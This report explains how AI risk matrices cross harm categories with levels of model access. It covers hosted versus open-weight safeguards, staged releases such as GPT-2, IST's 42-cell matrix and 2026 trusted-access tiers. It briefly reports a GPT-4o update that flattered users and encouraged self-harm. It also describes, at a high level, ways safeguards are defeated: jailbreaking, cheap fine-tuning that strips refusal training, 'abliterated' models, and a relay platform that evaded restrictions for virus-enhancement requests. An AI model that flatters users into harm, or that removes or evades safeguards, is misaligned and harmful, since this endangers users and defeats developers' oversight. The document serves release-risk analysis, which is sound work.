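# Mapping AI risks to levels of model access: how risk matrices are built, rated and used in release decisions

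## Why the same model poses different risks at different levels of access

The risk that an artificial intelligence (AI) model poses depends on what it can do, who can use it, how they can use it and who controls it. A model that can give good advice on growing a dangerous virus is a fairly small worry when only thirty of its developer's employees have access. The risk is greater when the public can question the model through a website, and greater still when anyone can copy and change it. A risk matrix is a table that records these judgments. Its rows are categories of harm, its columns are access levels (what a given group of users can do with the model), and each cell rates the risk of that harm at that level. Developers, researchers and governments use such tables, or looser versions of the same reasoning, when deciding how widely a model should circulate.

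### Weights, hosted access and fine-tuning

A language model is mostly a very large file of numbers, called weights. During training, computers run enormous amounts of text through the model and adjust the weights until it predicts that text well. The weights then determine the model's output for a given input, as NTIA, the US Commerce Department agency that reviewed open models under a presidential order, explains in its background chapter. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

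Most people who use AI have hosted access, which means the model and its weights stay on the provider's servers. Users type into an app, or a program sends requests through a programming interface (API), and they receive only the model's answers. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. People often call these models "open source", but the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by an international group of experts, says most of them come without the training code and data that the term implies.

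Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. It takes far less skill, money and computing power than building a model from scratch. The same process can improve a model's medical note-taking, teach it a neglected language, or make it comply with requests the original would refuse. Some providers also sell fine-tuning as a service, so a customer can alter a copy of a hosted model without holding its weights.

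How well a safeguard reduces misuse depends a good deal on whether it is built into the model or runs outside it. Refusal training, which teaches a model to turn down harmful requests, changes the weights, so anyone who downloads them also gets the training and can try to remove it. Filters that scan prompts and answers, monitoring for patterns of abuse, and identity checks run on the provider's machines, so they don't come with the download. Even if a developer ships a filter alongside the weights, the user can leave it switched off.

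### What a host can do and a publisher cannot

*Deployment corrections* (2023), a paper on how developers should respond when a model already in use turns out to be dangerous, describes the tools available to a host. In the summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a developer can block particular users, cap how many prompts they send, filter harmful output, prohibit certain uses or shut the model down. For models with public weights, the paper calls such restrictions "largely unenforceable". Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, go through the losses in more detail, and they add up to roughly this:

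| Control | Hosted model | Model with public weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filtering | The provider checks every prompt and answer | Users can run the model without the filter |
| Monitoring | The provider can look for abuse across accounts | The developer cannot see private use |
| Rate limits | The provider caps requests per user | Only the user's own hardware sets a limit |
| Banning users | The provider closes the account | There is no account to close |
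| Patching | One change reaches everybody | Each user decides whether to install it |
| Withdrawal | The provider switches the model off | Existing copies go on working |

A case from May 2026 shows roughly how well the middle column works in practice. Someone tried to use Claude, Anthropic's model, to prepare a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (Singh, 2026) reports that an automatic filter blocked the request. Anthropic then found that the request had come through an intermediary platform that relayed traffic to get around regional restrictions. It banned the accounts and worked with partners to take the relays down, but the operator returned under new identities. The platform also forwarded requests that Claude rejected to other models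 with weaker safeguards. Although the controls did not fully stop the operator, Anthropic could see the attempt, interrupt it and learn from it. A developer could have done none of this if its model had been running on the operator's own computers.

OpenAI (2024) made the same point to NTIA about several state-linked hacking groups that it and Microsoft had caught using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. It argued that with access to the weights, the groups would never have needed to deal with the company. OpenAI has an interest in this argument because it earns its money from hosted access, but the mechanism is hard to dispute.

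Levels of access differ most in whether a developer can patch or withdraw a model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, which the company cannot roll back in the same way. Platforms such as Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, can take a listing down, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts that as a real barrier to casual misusers. But removing a listing does not affect copies that people have already saved or passed on. The French company Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls distribution.

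A developer can publish a hosted model's weights later, but it cannot turn a published model back into a hosted one. If it misjudges the risks of a hosted model, it can stop further harm by fixing the mistake once someone notices. It cannot do this once the weights are public, so nearly all the useful checking has to happen before release.

Refusal training stays with a model when its weights are released, but it offers limited protection. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed techniques meant to make open models resist misuse. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that one skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and post the result for everyone else to download. Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search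 term "abliterated", slang for a model whose refusals someone has removed, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

Two things narrow the gap between open-weight and hosted models. The largest open-weight models need substantial computing power to run and fine-tune, so Tse and colleagues think the added danger at the frontier lies mainly with well-resourced groups. Users can also get past a hosted model's safeguards with clever prompts, and fine-tuning services can undo its refusal training. The gap is therefore wide but not absolute for filtering and monitoring, and close to absolute for withdrawal.

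### GPT-2, February to November 2019

OpenAI was among the first developers to treat release as a question of risk. On 14 February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it explained that it would withhold the full version because it feared the model would be used for fake news, impersonation and automated spam. It released a much smaller version instead and called the decision an experiment. It then released progressively larger versions, going from 124 million parameters (weights) in February to 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. OpenAI's early posts give the first three sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.

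OpenAI's release of GPT-2 is the original example of staged release, in which a developer widens access in steps and looks for problems between them. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that this was meant to let lessons from the smaller models inform decisions about the larger ones and to give the public time to become more sceptical of what it reads. Four outside institutions worked with OpenAI under research agreements. Cornell University researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91, and OpenAI took the small last increase as a reason to release the full model. A centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute showed that fine-tuned versions could produce propaganda for four ideologies,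 including jihadism and white supremacism. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. Its staff monitored online forums and found people discussing misuse but no sign of anyone building anything, though they could not see what states or skilled criminals were doing.

It is hard to say how much OpenAI achieved by delaying the full release of GPT-2. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a similar one five times as large. Each stage of the release also put weights on the internet permanently. But staging let OpenAI keep its decision about the largest model open. Only OpenAI had that model in February, selected partners had it from May, and everyone could download it in November. Until then, a bad finding from a partner could still have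 changed the plan.

OpenAI chose hosted access for GPT-3 in June 2020. It gave commercial reasons, but also said that starting narrow and broadening access over time was safer than publishing a model whose access "cannot be adjusted" if harmful uses appeared (OpenAI, 2020). That plan depends on keeping the weights secure. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before a planned release of the weights, and the weights leaked 12 days later (*The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, 2023).

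### Two harms, three access levels

Suppose a developer is worried about two harms from a capable model. The model might help someone make a biological weapon, and it might produce biased output, such as lower scores for job applicants with foreign names. The ratings below are invented.

| | Internal use only | Public hosted access | Downloadable weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bioweapons help | Low | Medium | High |
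| Biased output | Low | High | Medium |

The risk in the top row rises because few people can reach the model at first, then many can but face filters and bans, and finally the filters and bans are gone.

The bottom row follows a different pattern because bias needs no malicious user or broken safeguard. It reaches people through ordinary use, so it grows quickly once millions of people rely on the same hosted model. OpenAI acknowledged in 2020 that its closely supervised GPT-3 models produced biased text. Publishing the weights lets outside researchers examine the model directly and lets users correct it for their own language or region. But any remaining bias spreads into every product built on the model, and the developer can no longer fix all those products at once. The ratings in the invented grid are based on the assumption that the benefits slightly outweigh this harm. Someone else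 might reasonably put "High" in the last cell, but the rows would still differ, because bias would have peaked one column earlier than bioweapons help. Brammer (2023), in *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, used expert judgment and found a similar pattern, in which the risk of malicious use rises with access while the risk of reinforcing bias fluctuates.

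Classifying a model only as "open" or "closed" leaves out these differences in risk. Keeping the example model closed limits the bioweapons risk but leaves the bias problem at its worst, because the public hosted version is also a closed model. The two categories also omit the levels in between, such as a hosted model that customers can fine-tune or weights that only vetted researchers receive.

They also hide differences between models. In July 2026, after the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to the best American systems, dozens of companies signed a letter urging the US government not to restrict open weights. Anthropic did not sign, and reports cast it as the opponent of openness. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never advocated a ban, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO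 Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). In the grid, a model that knows nothing useful about weapons is rated "Low" across the whole top row. The disagreement is then about which models' ratings rise with greater access, and by how much.

### What a matrix is for

The most direct use of a risk matrix is to choose a release posture, meaning the developer's whole decision about which groups get which access level, under what conditions and in what order. Tse and colleagues write that the question is often which release channel suits a model, rather than whether to release it at all. In the invented grid, the top right cell would be a reason not to publish the weights. The grid would also give the developer reason to address bias before the public launch, perhaps by ruling out uses such as hiring or by giving auditors deeper access than ordinary users get. A developer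 who looked only at the worst row would miss the need to address bias.

A matrix also helps evaluators decide what to test. For the hosted column, they test the system as customers will use it, with its filters running. That test is almost irrelevant to the weights column, and OpenAI told NTIA in 2024 that assessments should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model, including by fine-tuning. The bias row needs evidence from many languages and many kinds of decision, which outsiders are often better placed to collect. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford University report, recommended audits during staged release. It also suggested that a neutral board choose who gets early access, because auditors picked by the developer may fear losing their access if they publish unflattering findings.

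A risk matrix also makes a release decision easier to explain and to challenge. When OpenAI released the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2, it listed the factors it had considered, including ease of use, demand, expert opinion and the likelihood that others would soon replicate the model. It did not say how much weight it gave each one, so critics could dispute little except the conclusion. With a matrix, a regulator or rival researcher can accept eleven of twelve cells and ask for the evidence behind the other one.

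## Levels of access, from internal use to open weights

The columns of a risk matrix need definitions precise enough that two people looking at the same release would pick the same column. This is hard because a release determines who may use the model, what they can do with it, which safeguards are running, and whether the developer can reverse any of these decisions.

### Solaiman's gradient

Most later scales start from the six levels in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, by Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, which draws on systems announced between 2018 and 2022. Only the developer has access to a fully closed system, and the public may not know it exists. Google's image generator Imagen and DeepMind's language model Gopher were fully closed, though the public knew about both. Under gradual or staged release, access widens over time, as it did with GPT-2. Hosted access is through a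 website or chat app. Cloud or API access is through an API, which sometimes allows fine-tuning. A downloadable system comes with its weights but lacks some other component, such as the training data. A fully open system comes with everything, including data, code and documentation. One of Solaiman's examples is BLOOM, a multilingual model that more than a thousand researchers built in public. The more open a system is, the more easily outsiders can study it and the harder it is for the developer to control its risks.

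Staged release fits awkwardly on this scale because it describes when people get access, while the other five levels describe what they get. Solaiman classifies GPT-2 as "staged" because OpenAI first released it that way, though anyone can now download it. She treats gating, or choosing who gets access, as a separate decision that developers can make for hosted, API or downloadable systems, so an API with forty approved users is at the same level as one open to the public.

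### The seven IST levels

Brammer reworked the gradient for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) into seven levels. She dropped staged release, merged apps and APIs, added a level for publishing a technical paper, and split downloads by whether the developer screens applicants.

| IST level | What users get | What control the developer keeps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0. Fully closed | Nothing, unless they work for the developer | All of it |
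| 1. Paper publication | A technical description, sometimes with training settings or code | All control of the model, none of the published knowledge |
| 2. Query API | The model's answers | Filters, rate limits, and the power to cut users off |
| 3. Modular API | Answers plus some components or details of how the model works, but no fine-tuning | Logs of use, and the power to cut users off |
| 4. Gated download | A copy of the model, after registering or applying | Some knowledge of who has a copy, and terms of use |
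| 5. Non-gated download | A copy, with no application | A count of downloads, and any components it held back |
| 6. Fully open | Every component | None |

Although readers of a paper get no model, Brammer includes Level 1 because a paper can prove that a capability is possible and save others much of the work of reproducing it. The people who gain most are skilled enough to apply the published method but could not have discovered it themselves. A developer worried about copycats has reason to keep this column, which it could drop if it worried only about misuse of its own model.

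Level 3 is for researchers who need to see more than the model's answers. Brammer's version rules out fine-tuning, and she warns that its users might still learn enough to reverse-engineer parts of the model.

Brammer's download levels are looser than they appear, since they allow for a developer that publishes some components but withholds the weights. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) points out that what people call "open source" covers both Level 5 and Level 6, and that the risks and benefits depend on which combination of components a developer publishes. Brammer calls her scale reductive because it leaves out the timing of a release and every limit on distribution except gating.

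### Structured access and the break at the weights

Levels 2 and 3 are forms of structured access, an approach Toby Shevlane named in *Structured access* (2022). A developer lets people interact with a model without handing it over, to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading widely while preserving access to safe ones. The developer has to restrict how people use the system, for example with filters, and stop them from getting round the restrictions by modifying or copying the model. Hosting the model helps with both. Brammer uses the same term for the gradual release of a model's components over time, which is closer to staged release.

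Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, describe what changes once the weights are widely available. They name five properties:

1. Broader access. Developers can restrict who may download, but they struggle to enforce the restriction, so the weights may in effect be public. Expertise and computing costs still shut some people out.
2. Greater customisability. Users can fine-tune the model, compress it or cut parts out of it, in ways no hosted service would offer.
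3. Local use. A hospital or bank can run the model on its own machines without sending confidential records to the developer.
4. No recall. Copies that people have already saved stay in use.
5. Weak monitoring. The developer cannot see private use, but a platform that rents the model out at least knows which model it is running, so the developer may be able to arrange some monitoring there.

Breadth of access and customisability are matters of degree. Millions of people use hosted models, and OpenAI was already letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 in January 2024. But a developer cannot recall weights once they are public, so the scale needs a hard line there. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) draws the line in the same place. Kapoor and colleagues call their own split between open and closed models "reductive, but useful", and two categories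 are nearly enough for judging whether a developer can undo its decision.

The other four properties have both benefits and risks. For example, the privacy that lets a hospital protect its records also lets a criminal hide his prompts. Tse and colleagues add that a provider can put a hidden watermark in everything its hosted model generates, which helps platforms spot fake images and text, but anyone running the weights can leave the watermark out.

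### Levels that 2026 practice added

Between Level 0 and Level 5, the older scales mostly describe interfaces. Developers in 2026 make many of their distinctions within a single interface, by applying different safeguards to different users.

In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it describes as the same underlying model. Anyone could use Fable 5, but separate AI systems called classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by harvesting its answers. They passed such requests to an older, weaker model, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, without the cyber classifiers. Both would sit at IST's Level 2, but a matrix for cyberattacks needs to distinguish Fable 5's safety-filtered public access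 from Mythos 5's trusted access. Anthropic also planned to give selected biologists a version with the biology safeguards removed and the cyber safeguards still in place, so one person can have trusted access in one row of a matrix and ordinary public access in another.

The number of people given trusted access varies widely. In April 2026, Anthropic was giving an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to only about 40 organisations, while OpenAI was adding tiers to a programme meant to reach many more defenders, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI had started that programme in February with automated identity checks for individuals. By late 2026, access depended on both the user's tier and the model. OpenAI offers its standard safeguards to everybody, a tier called Daybreak Blue to approved individuals and organisations, and Daybreak Red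 to approved organisations only. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, where reduced refusals require Red. A specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires Red plus a further approval. Approved organisations still have to switch on the reduced refusals, and they may not resell access or pass it to their customers.

These conditions address known weaknesses in vetting. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology questions, recommends giving verified scientists access to some of that material if their institutions oversee them. It also warns that users can share or fake credentials, that institutions differ in how well they supervise, and that identity checks do not reveal intentions. OpenAI's ban on resale and its requirement for phishing-resistant logins help with shared and stolen accounts but do little about a verified user with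 bad intentions.

The most restricted level of access is better called "internal use only" than "fully closed", because a company's own staff may use the model every day. Access can also differ among staff. On 12 June 2026 the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order extended to the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it cut off all customers the same day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced that access would return on 1 July. The episode was also a thorough test of recall, which worked within hours because Anthropic hosted the models. The decision to withdraw access was the government's.

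The 2026 levels map onto the older scale like this:

| Level in 2026 practice | Nearest IST level | What the IST level leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal use only | 0 | Which staff can use the model, and for what |
| Trusted access | 2 | Vetting, and safeguards lifted for particular subjects |
| Safety-filtered public access | 2 | Which requests the filters block or divert |
| Hosted fine-tuning | None | Level 3 gives insight into the model but forbids changing it |
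| Gated download | 4 | How likely an approved user is to pass the weights on |
| Public weights | 5 and 6 | Who has the hardware to run them |

### Whether access is one ordered scale

Numbering the levels implies that each gives more access than the last. That is true only if everyone with access at the lower level also has it at the higher one and can still do everything they could before. Public weights meet this condition relative to gated weights, but other pairs do not. Trusted access gives stronger capabilities to fewer people than filtered public access does. IST's modular API lets researchers look inside a model but not change it, while hosted fine-tuning lets customers change a model without looking inside. Level 1 is also out of order on reversibility, since a developer can shut down a Level 2 service but cannot unpublish a Level 1 paper.

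Whether such pairs matter depends on the harm. For bioweapons, a few skilled people using a model without safeguards may pose more risk than millions using it with them, while for biased output the millions pose more. Assessors can still put the levels in columns as long as they rate each cell separately and don't assume that ratings rise from left to right, since Brammer's own ratings for bias don't.

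Some writers have dropped the single scale. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, sorts existing approaches into those that treat openness as a gradient, as a score and as a yes-or-no matter, and includes one that tracks each component separately. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose sorting access by the user's purpose. The lowest tier, for learning, offers modest models with open weights. In the middle tier, for research and development, users are asked to identify themselves as capability rises. The top tier offers frontier models only to vetted organisations and never as a public download. Regulators would assign each system to the highest tier indicated by its capability, autonomy, field of use or declared purpose. This may be a sensible way to decide who gets access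 to what, but the tiers would not work as the axis of a risk matrix, because a column set partly by dangerous capability already contains part of the rating that belongs in the cell.

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) makes a more useful change by separating whether something is available from whether people can use it. It splits access into three parts. Resourcing covers hardware, hosting and running costs. Technical usability covers interfaces, tools and the skill they require. Utility is whether the model does what a person needs, such as working in their own language or with images as well as text.

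The resources needed to run a model matter most for very large models. Llama 3.1 405B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, has 405 billion parameters. At the original precision of two bytes each, they fill 810 gigabytes of graphics memory. Loading them takes 11 Nvidia H100 chips, which hold 80 gigabytes each. Handling the longest text the model accepts takes another 123 gigabytes, raising the total to 12 chips. At about $25,000 each, the chips cost $300,000, excluding servers and electricity. Rounding the parameters to one byte each cuts this to at least eight chips and $200,000, but may reduce quality. DeepSeek v3, a Chinese open-weight model, needed about $256,000 of chips.

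In early 2025, people could instead pay a hosting company $16 for every million tokens (word fragments) that the Llama model wrote. At that price, $300,000 buys almost 19 billion tokens, not counting the smaller charge for input. Few individuals would buy the machines, so in practice most users of this open-weight model used a hosted version. The hosting company could log prompts and close accounts, even though Meta could not. Many of the controls in the hosted column are therefore still available, but a third party decides whether to use them.

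The hardware barrier only partly limits who can run a very large model. Groups can rent chips by the hour instead of buying them, and other developers can train smaller models to imitate a large one. Versions of DeepSeek-R1 made this way run on a single chip, and the smaller ones on a personal computer. They are weaker than the original, so whether they matter depends on how much capability the harm requires. An assessor rating the public-weights column for a very large model should therefore state who could run it at release and expect that group to grow.

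Easier-to-use software can widen access to a model without any new release. Deepfake apps put a simple interface on image models whose weights were already public, so using them no longer took technical skill. People, some of them minors, have used these apps to make sexual images of others without consent.

Researchers may also be granted access that they cannot yet use. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) examined ten programmes that give academics access to frontier AI. For eight or nine of them, the published terms did not clearly establish that academics who won an award could use it for the intended research without further approval from their own university. That count includes unclear cases and relies on public information, but it suggests that developers who measure outside scrutiny of their models by counting awards may overstate it.

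### Four hard cases

In February 2023 Meta released its LLaMA language model under a non-commercial licence. It reviewed applications case by case and planned to approve academics, industry researchers, and people in government and civil society. The weights leaked a week after Meta began taking requests, and modified versions spread quickly. The leak moved LLaMA from Level 4 on IST's scale to close to Level 5 without any decision by Meta. Kapoor and colleagues cite the leak to show that developers struggle to enforce limits on who may use downloadable weights.

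Gating fails easily at scale because a single leak is enough to make the weights public. Suppose each approved recipient has a 1% chance of leaking the weights, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is about 10% with 10 recipients and about 63% with 100. The 1% is invented, but the pattern holds for any similar figure. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* says that gating still creates a barrier, which may be true for a dozen trusted laboratories. A gated download with hundreds of recipients is better rated as public weights with a short delay.

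With hosted fine-tuning, the provider keeps the weights. Solaiman's gradient includes it under API access, IST's scale omits it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives it a separate level, with GPT-5 as the example. A separate level seems right, because users can change how the model behaves. Toh and Jain note that when someone uses such a service to remove a model's safety training, the provider can detect the attack and revoke the result. Ordinary fine-tuning data also sometimes weakens a model's safeguards, so well-meaning customers can cause harm by accident. Hosted fine-tuning therefore resembles open weights in that users can weaken a model's refusals, but the provider can still monitor use and withdraw the model, as with any other API.

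Access levels describe what people can do with a model, so they also apply when a model is stolen rather than released. A thief with a copy of the weights can do nearly everything that a public download would allow. At least at first, only the thief has the weights, but the thief may be better equipped than the average downloader to run a large model, and the developer may not know about the theft. The ratings for internal use and hosted access should therefore include the chance of theft, and a developer with weak security has less justification for low ratings in those columns. Collecting a hosted model's answers to train an imitation, which Anthropic tries to block with classifiers, is a milder form of the same problem because it copies some of the model's abilities but not its weights.

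Meta described Llama 2, LLaMA's successor, as open source, but its licence required a fee from developers with more than 700 million users and forbade using the model to train other models. The fee affects only a few of the largest companies, and everyone else can download the same weights. A matrix about misuse should therefore group Llama 2 with other publicly downloadable models. Solaiman and colleagues note that custom licences can be hard to enforce, and criminals have no reason to follow them.

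Licences have more force against companies that can be sued, including the hosts through which most people reach a very large model. A licence that required hosts to keep filters and logs running would restore some of the control the developer gave up, at least over ordinary users, but a well-funded group with its own chips could ignore it.

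## Harm categories, and the first matrix to cross them with access levels

After choosing the columns of a risk matrix, an assessor chooses the rows. Brammer's seven access levels were the columns of what appears to be the first published matrix of this kind, which IST released in December 2023. It has six rows and 42 cells. AI has changed a great deal since then, and some of the ratings were informed guesses even at the time. But Brammer gives a reason for almost every cell, so readers can check the reasoning. Many of the matrix's problems come from the choice of rows.

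### How IST built the matrix

Over about six months, IST held closed-door meetings with AI developers, researchers and practitioners, interviewed experts, and sent a survey to people at leading AI companies, think tanks, governments and universities. Brammer drew the risk categories from these sources and from IST's own research, and the working group then revised the ratings through many rounds of debate. She names fifteen contributors, who do not necessarily endorse everything in the result. She does not say how many people answered the survey or how the group settled its disagreements.

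Each cell has one of five ratings: relatively low, low-medium, medium, medium-high or relatively high. None corresponds to a number of deaths, a sum of money or a probability, so a "high" for bias and a "high" for malicious use may not be equally bad. Brammer also rates a risk higher where there are unknowns, writing that "risk is amplified" there. A high rating can therefore mean that a harm is likely and serious, or that nobody knows how likely or serious it is.

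The six rows are:

- Fueling a race to the bottom. Developers cut corners on safety, security and ethics to get models out before their rivals.
- Malicious use. People use a model to harm others. Brammer lists fraud and other crime, attacks on democracy and social cohesion, human rights abuses, disruption of critical infrastructure, and conflict between states.
- Capability overhang. A model turns out to have abilities that its developer did not foresee.
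- Compliance failure. Developers or users can't or won't follow safety procedures, checks and laws.
- Taking the human out of the loop. A model makes decisions and acts on them without a person checking, or improves or copies itself.
- Reinforcing bias. A model with biased training data or a flawed design entrenches existing prejudice and inequality.

### Upstream and downstream risk

Brammer also labels each row by where the risk comes from. A risk is upstream if it results from the developer's choices in designing, training or tuning the model, and downstream if it results from what users do with it. Policymakers can use the label to see whose behaviour they need to change. The label also affects the ratings, because leading developers usually have more money, computing power and expertise than users, even malicious ones. Upstream risk tends to build up when a developer fails to act, for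 example by not enforcing its own safety mechanisms, while downstream risk tends to build up through users' actions, such as fine-tuning a model for crime.

Some risks are best reduced at a different stage from the one where they arise. *A Lifecycle Approach to AI Risk Reduction* (Kangeter, 2024), IST's follow-up to the matrix, therefore labels risks and remedies separately. Malicious use is a downstream risk, but a developer can address it upstream by simulating attacks on the model before release. Members of Kangeter's working group also thought that isolating upstream risks might help show which harms a developer could have foreseen, which bears on its legal duty of care.

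Sources apply these labels differently. Brammer puts taking the human out of the loop in both groups, while Kangeter gives it as an example of downstream risk. This difference affects whether a regulator would look first at the company that trained an autonomous system or at the customer who let it run unsupervised.

### The 42 cells

These ratings come from Brammer's written explanation of each row. For compliance failure, she first rates Levels 4 and 5 the same, then raises Level 5 by one step. The table uses the later rating.

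| Risk category | Source | 0. Fully closed | 1. Paper | 2. Query API | 3. Modular API | 4. Gated download | 5. Non-gated download | 6. Fully open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Race to the bottom | Upstream | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium-high | High | High |
| Malicious use | Downstream | Low | Low | Low-medium | Medium | Medium-high | Medium-high | High |
| Capability overhang | Upstream | Low | Low-medium | Low | Low | Medium-high | Medium-high | High |
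| Compliance failure | Both | Low | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium-high | High |
| Human out of the loop | Both | Low | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium-high | High |
| Reinforcing bias | Upstream | Medium-high | Low | High | Medium-high | Medium | Medium | Medium |

Five of the seven "high" cells are in the fully open column. The other two are the race to the bottom at non-gated download and bias at the query API. Compliance failure and taking the human out of the loop have the same rating as each other at every access level, for much the same reason. The developer enforces the rules until someone else has a copy of the model.

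The rating for malicious use rises or stays the same at each step from left to right. Closed models and papers rate low because building or reverse-engineering a model takes a lot of money and skill. Users of a query API can try jailbreaking, or wording a request so that the model ignores its safeguards. A modular API shows them more of how the model works, and downloading the model lets them change it.

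To justify the final step to "high", Brammer cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 13B for less than $200. The experiment is poor evidence for a difference between Levels 5 and 6, because Llama 2 came without its training data, so it wasn't fully open, and the researchers didn't need it to be. The jump in risk should come wherever the weights become available. Brammer's download levels also include releases that withhold the weights, and her lower rating for Level 5 is easier to defend for those.

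### Rows that fall as access widens

Brammer concludes that only the risk of reinforcing bias fluctuates as access increases, but her ratings for the race to the bottom and capability overhang also drop at one point.

The bias ratings combine how many people a biased model reaches with how easily outsiders can find the bias and get it fixed. A fully closed model rates medium-high because the company may build it into products while nobody outside can examine it. A technical paper rates low because it can reveal where bias might come from. The query API, for which Brammer's example was ChatGPT, rates worst because millions of people may use the model and see only its answers. A modular API has fewer and more expert users, who are less likely to act blindly on a biased answer and more likely to report it. Downloads rate medium. In Brammer's view, fewer people have the hardware to run a model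 and those who do can inspect it more closely, but they may never install a corrected version. Full openness makes bias easiest to find but old copies hardest to replace, and she judges that these effects roughly cancel out.

The drop from medium-high to low at Level 1 is hard to accept. If a company already uses a biased model in its products, publishing a paper about it doesn't protect the people who use those products. Someone still has to read the paper, notice the problem and persuade the company to fix it. The low rating makes more sense for a model that nobody uses, but in that case Level 0 should be low as well.

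The ratings for downloads depend on the shaky assumption that there are few users. One company can download a model and put it into a product used by millions, and many people use open weights through hosting companies, as with Llama 3.1 405B. An assessor in 2026 would have to count everyone affected by the model's output, however it reaches them, and might well rate popular open weights as high as a popular chatbot.

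The risk rating for capability overhang drops at the two API levels because the developer can watch how people use the model and cut off access if something goes wrong. Brammer considers how likely an unexpected ability is to appear, how likely it is to lead to other harms, and how likely the developer is to find and deal with it first. She rates a paper slightly higher than an API because nobody can control what readers do with published information, although she thinks outsiders are unlikely to detect an unforeseen ability just by reading about the model.

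This row is about control more than discovery. The working group believed that third parties make most discoveries of this kind, using models released outside the company. In one of Brammer's examples, a user with hosted access got ChatGPT to simulate an entire computer. People may therefore find the most surprises in hosted models, and the low rating for these models is justified only if the developer notices in time. The weakness of the low rating at Level 0 is that the developer, despite having complete control over the model, lacks the outsiders who usually make the discoveries.

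Brammer rates the risk of a race to the bottom as medium for a paper, low for a query API and medium for a modular API, based on how much each kind of release teaches competitors. A paper may explain how a model works, whereas answers from an API reveal much less. Once a strong model is downloadable, everyone can start from it, so rivals may cut corners to stay ahead. She assumes a winner-takes-all market, in which the company whose model people adopt gains at the expense of the others.

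Even on that assumption, the row leaves out much of the race that Brammer describes. She writes that leading laboratories were already in an all-out race in 2023, and notes that most of them offered their best models only through apps and APIs. A successful hosted product can push competitors to hurry without teaching them anything technical. The low rating at Level 2 covers the information that a hosted model gives away, but little of that pressure.

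### Capability, users and benefits

Brammer asks about "highly capable" models without specifying how capable the model in the matrix is. Her examples of fully open models include BLOOM, the multilingual research model, so the matrix, read literally, would give BLOOM the same high rating for malicious use as a much stronger system released years later. Yet models with the same level of access can differ enormously in ability. Zhang reports that when OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b before publishing its weights in August 2025, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model on tacit biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The rating for such a model should depend on results like that one. The simplest fix is to draw up a separate matrix for each model, state what the model can do at the top, and redo the ratings when a new version appears.

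Brammer also counts users in one row and ignores them in another, rating a modular API safer than a query API for bias because it has fewer users, but more dangerous for malicious use because each user learns more. The second rating may be right for crimes that require expertise, but for simple fraud, an app with millions of users could easily be the bigger risk. Solaiman and colleagues note that ease of use also matters, for hosted models as well as downloadable ones. An assessor could account for this by deciding who the likely offenders are in each row before rating any cells.

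Brammer deliberately leaves the benefits of access out of the ratings because IST's project was about reducing harm. She discusses them separately, naming better scientific scrutiny, more competition and less control by a few large companies. She argues that most of these benefits need time and resources from users, developers and regulators, whereas a small group can sometimes cause harm without significant new resources. That is a reason to take rare disasters seriously, but not to ignore benefits that reduce the harm being rated.

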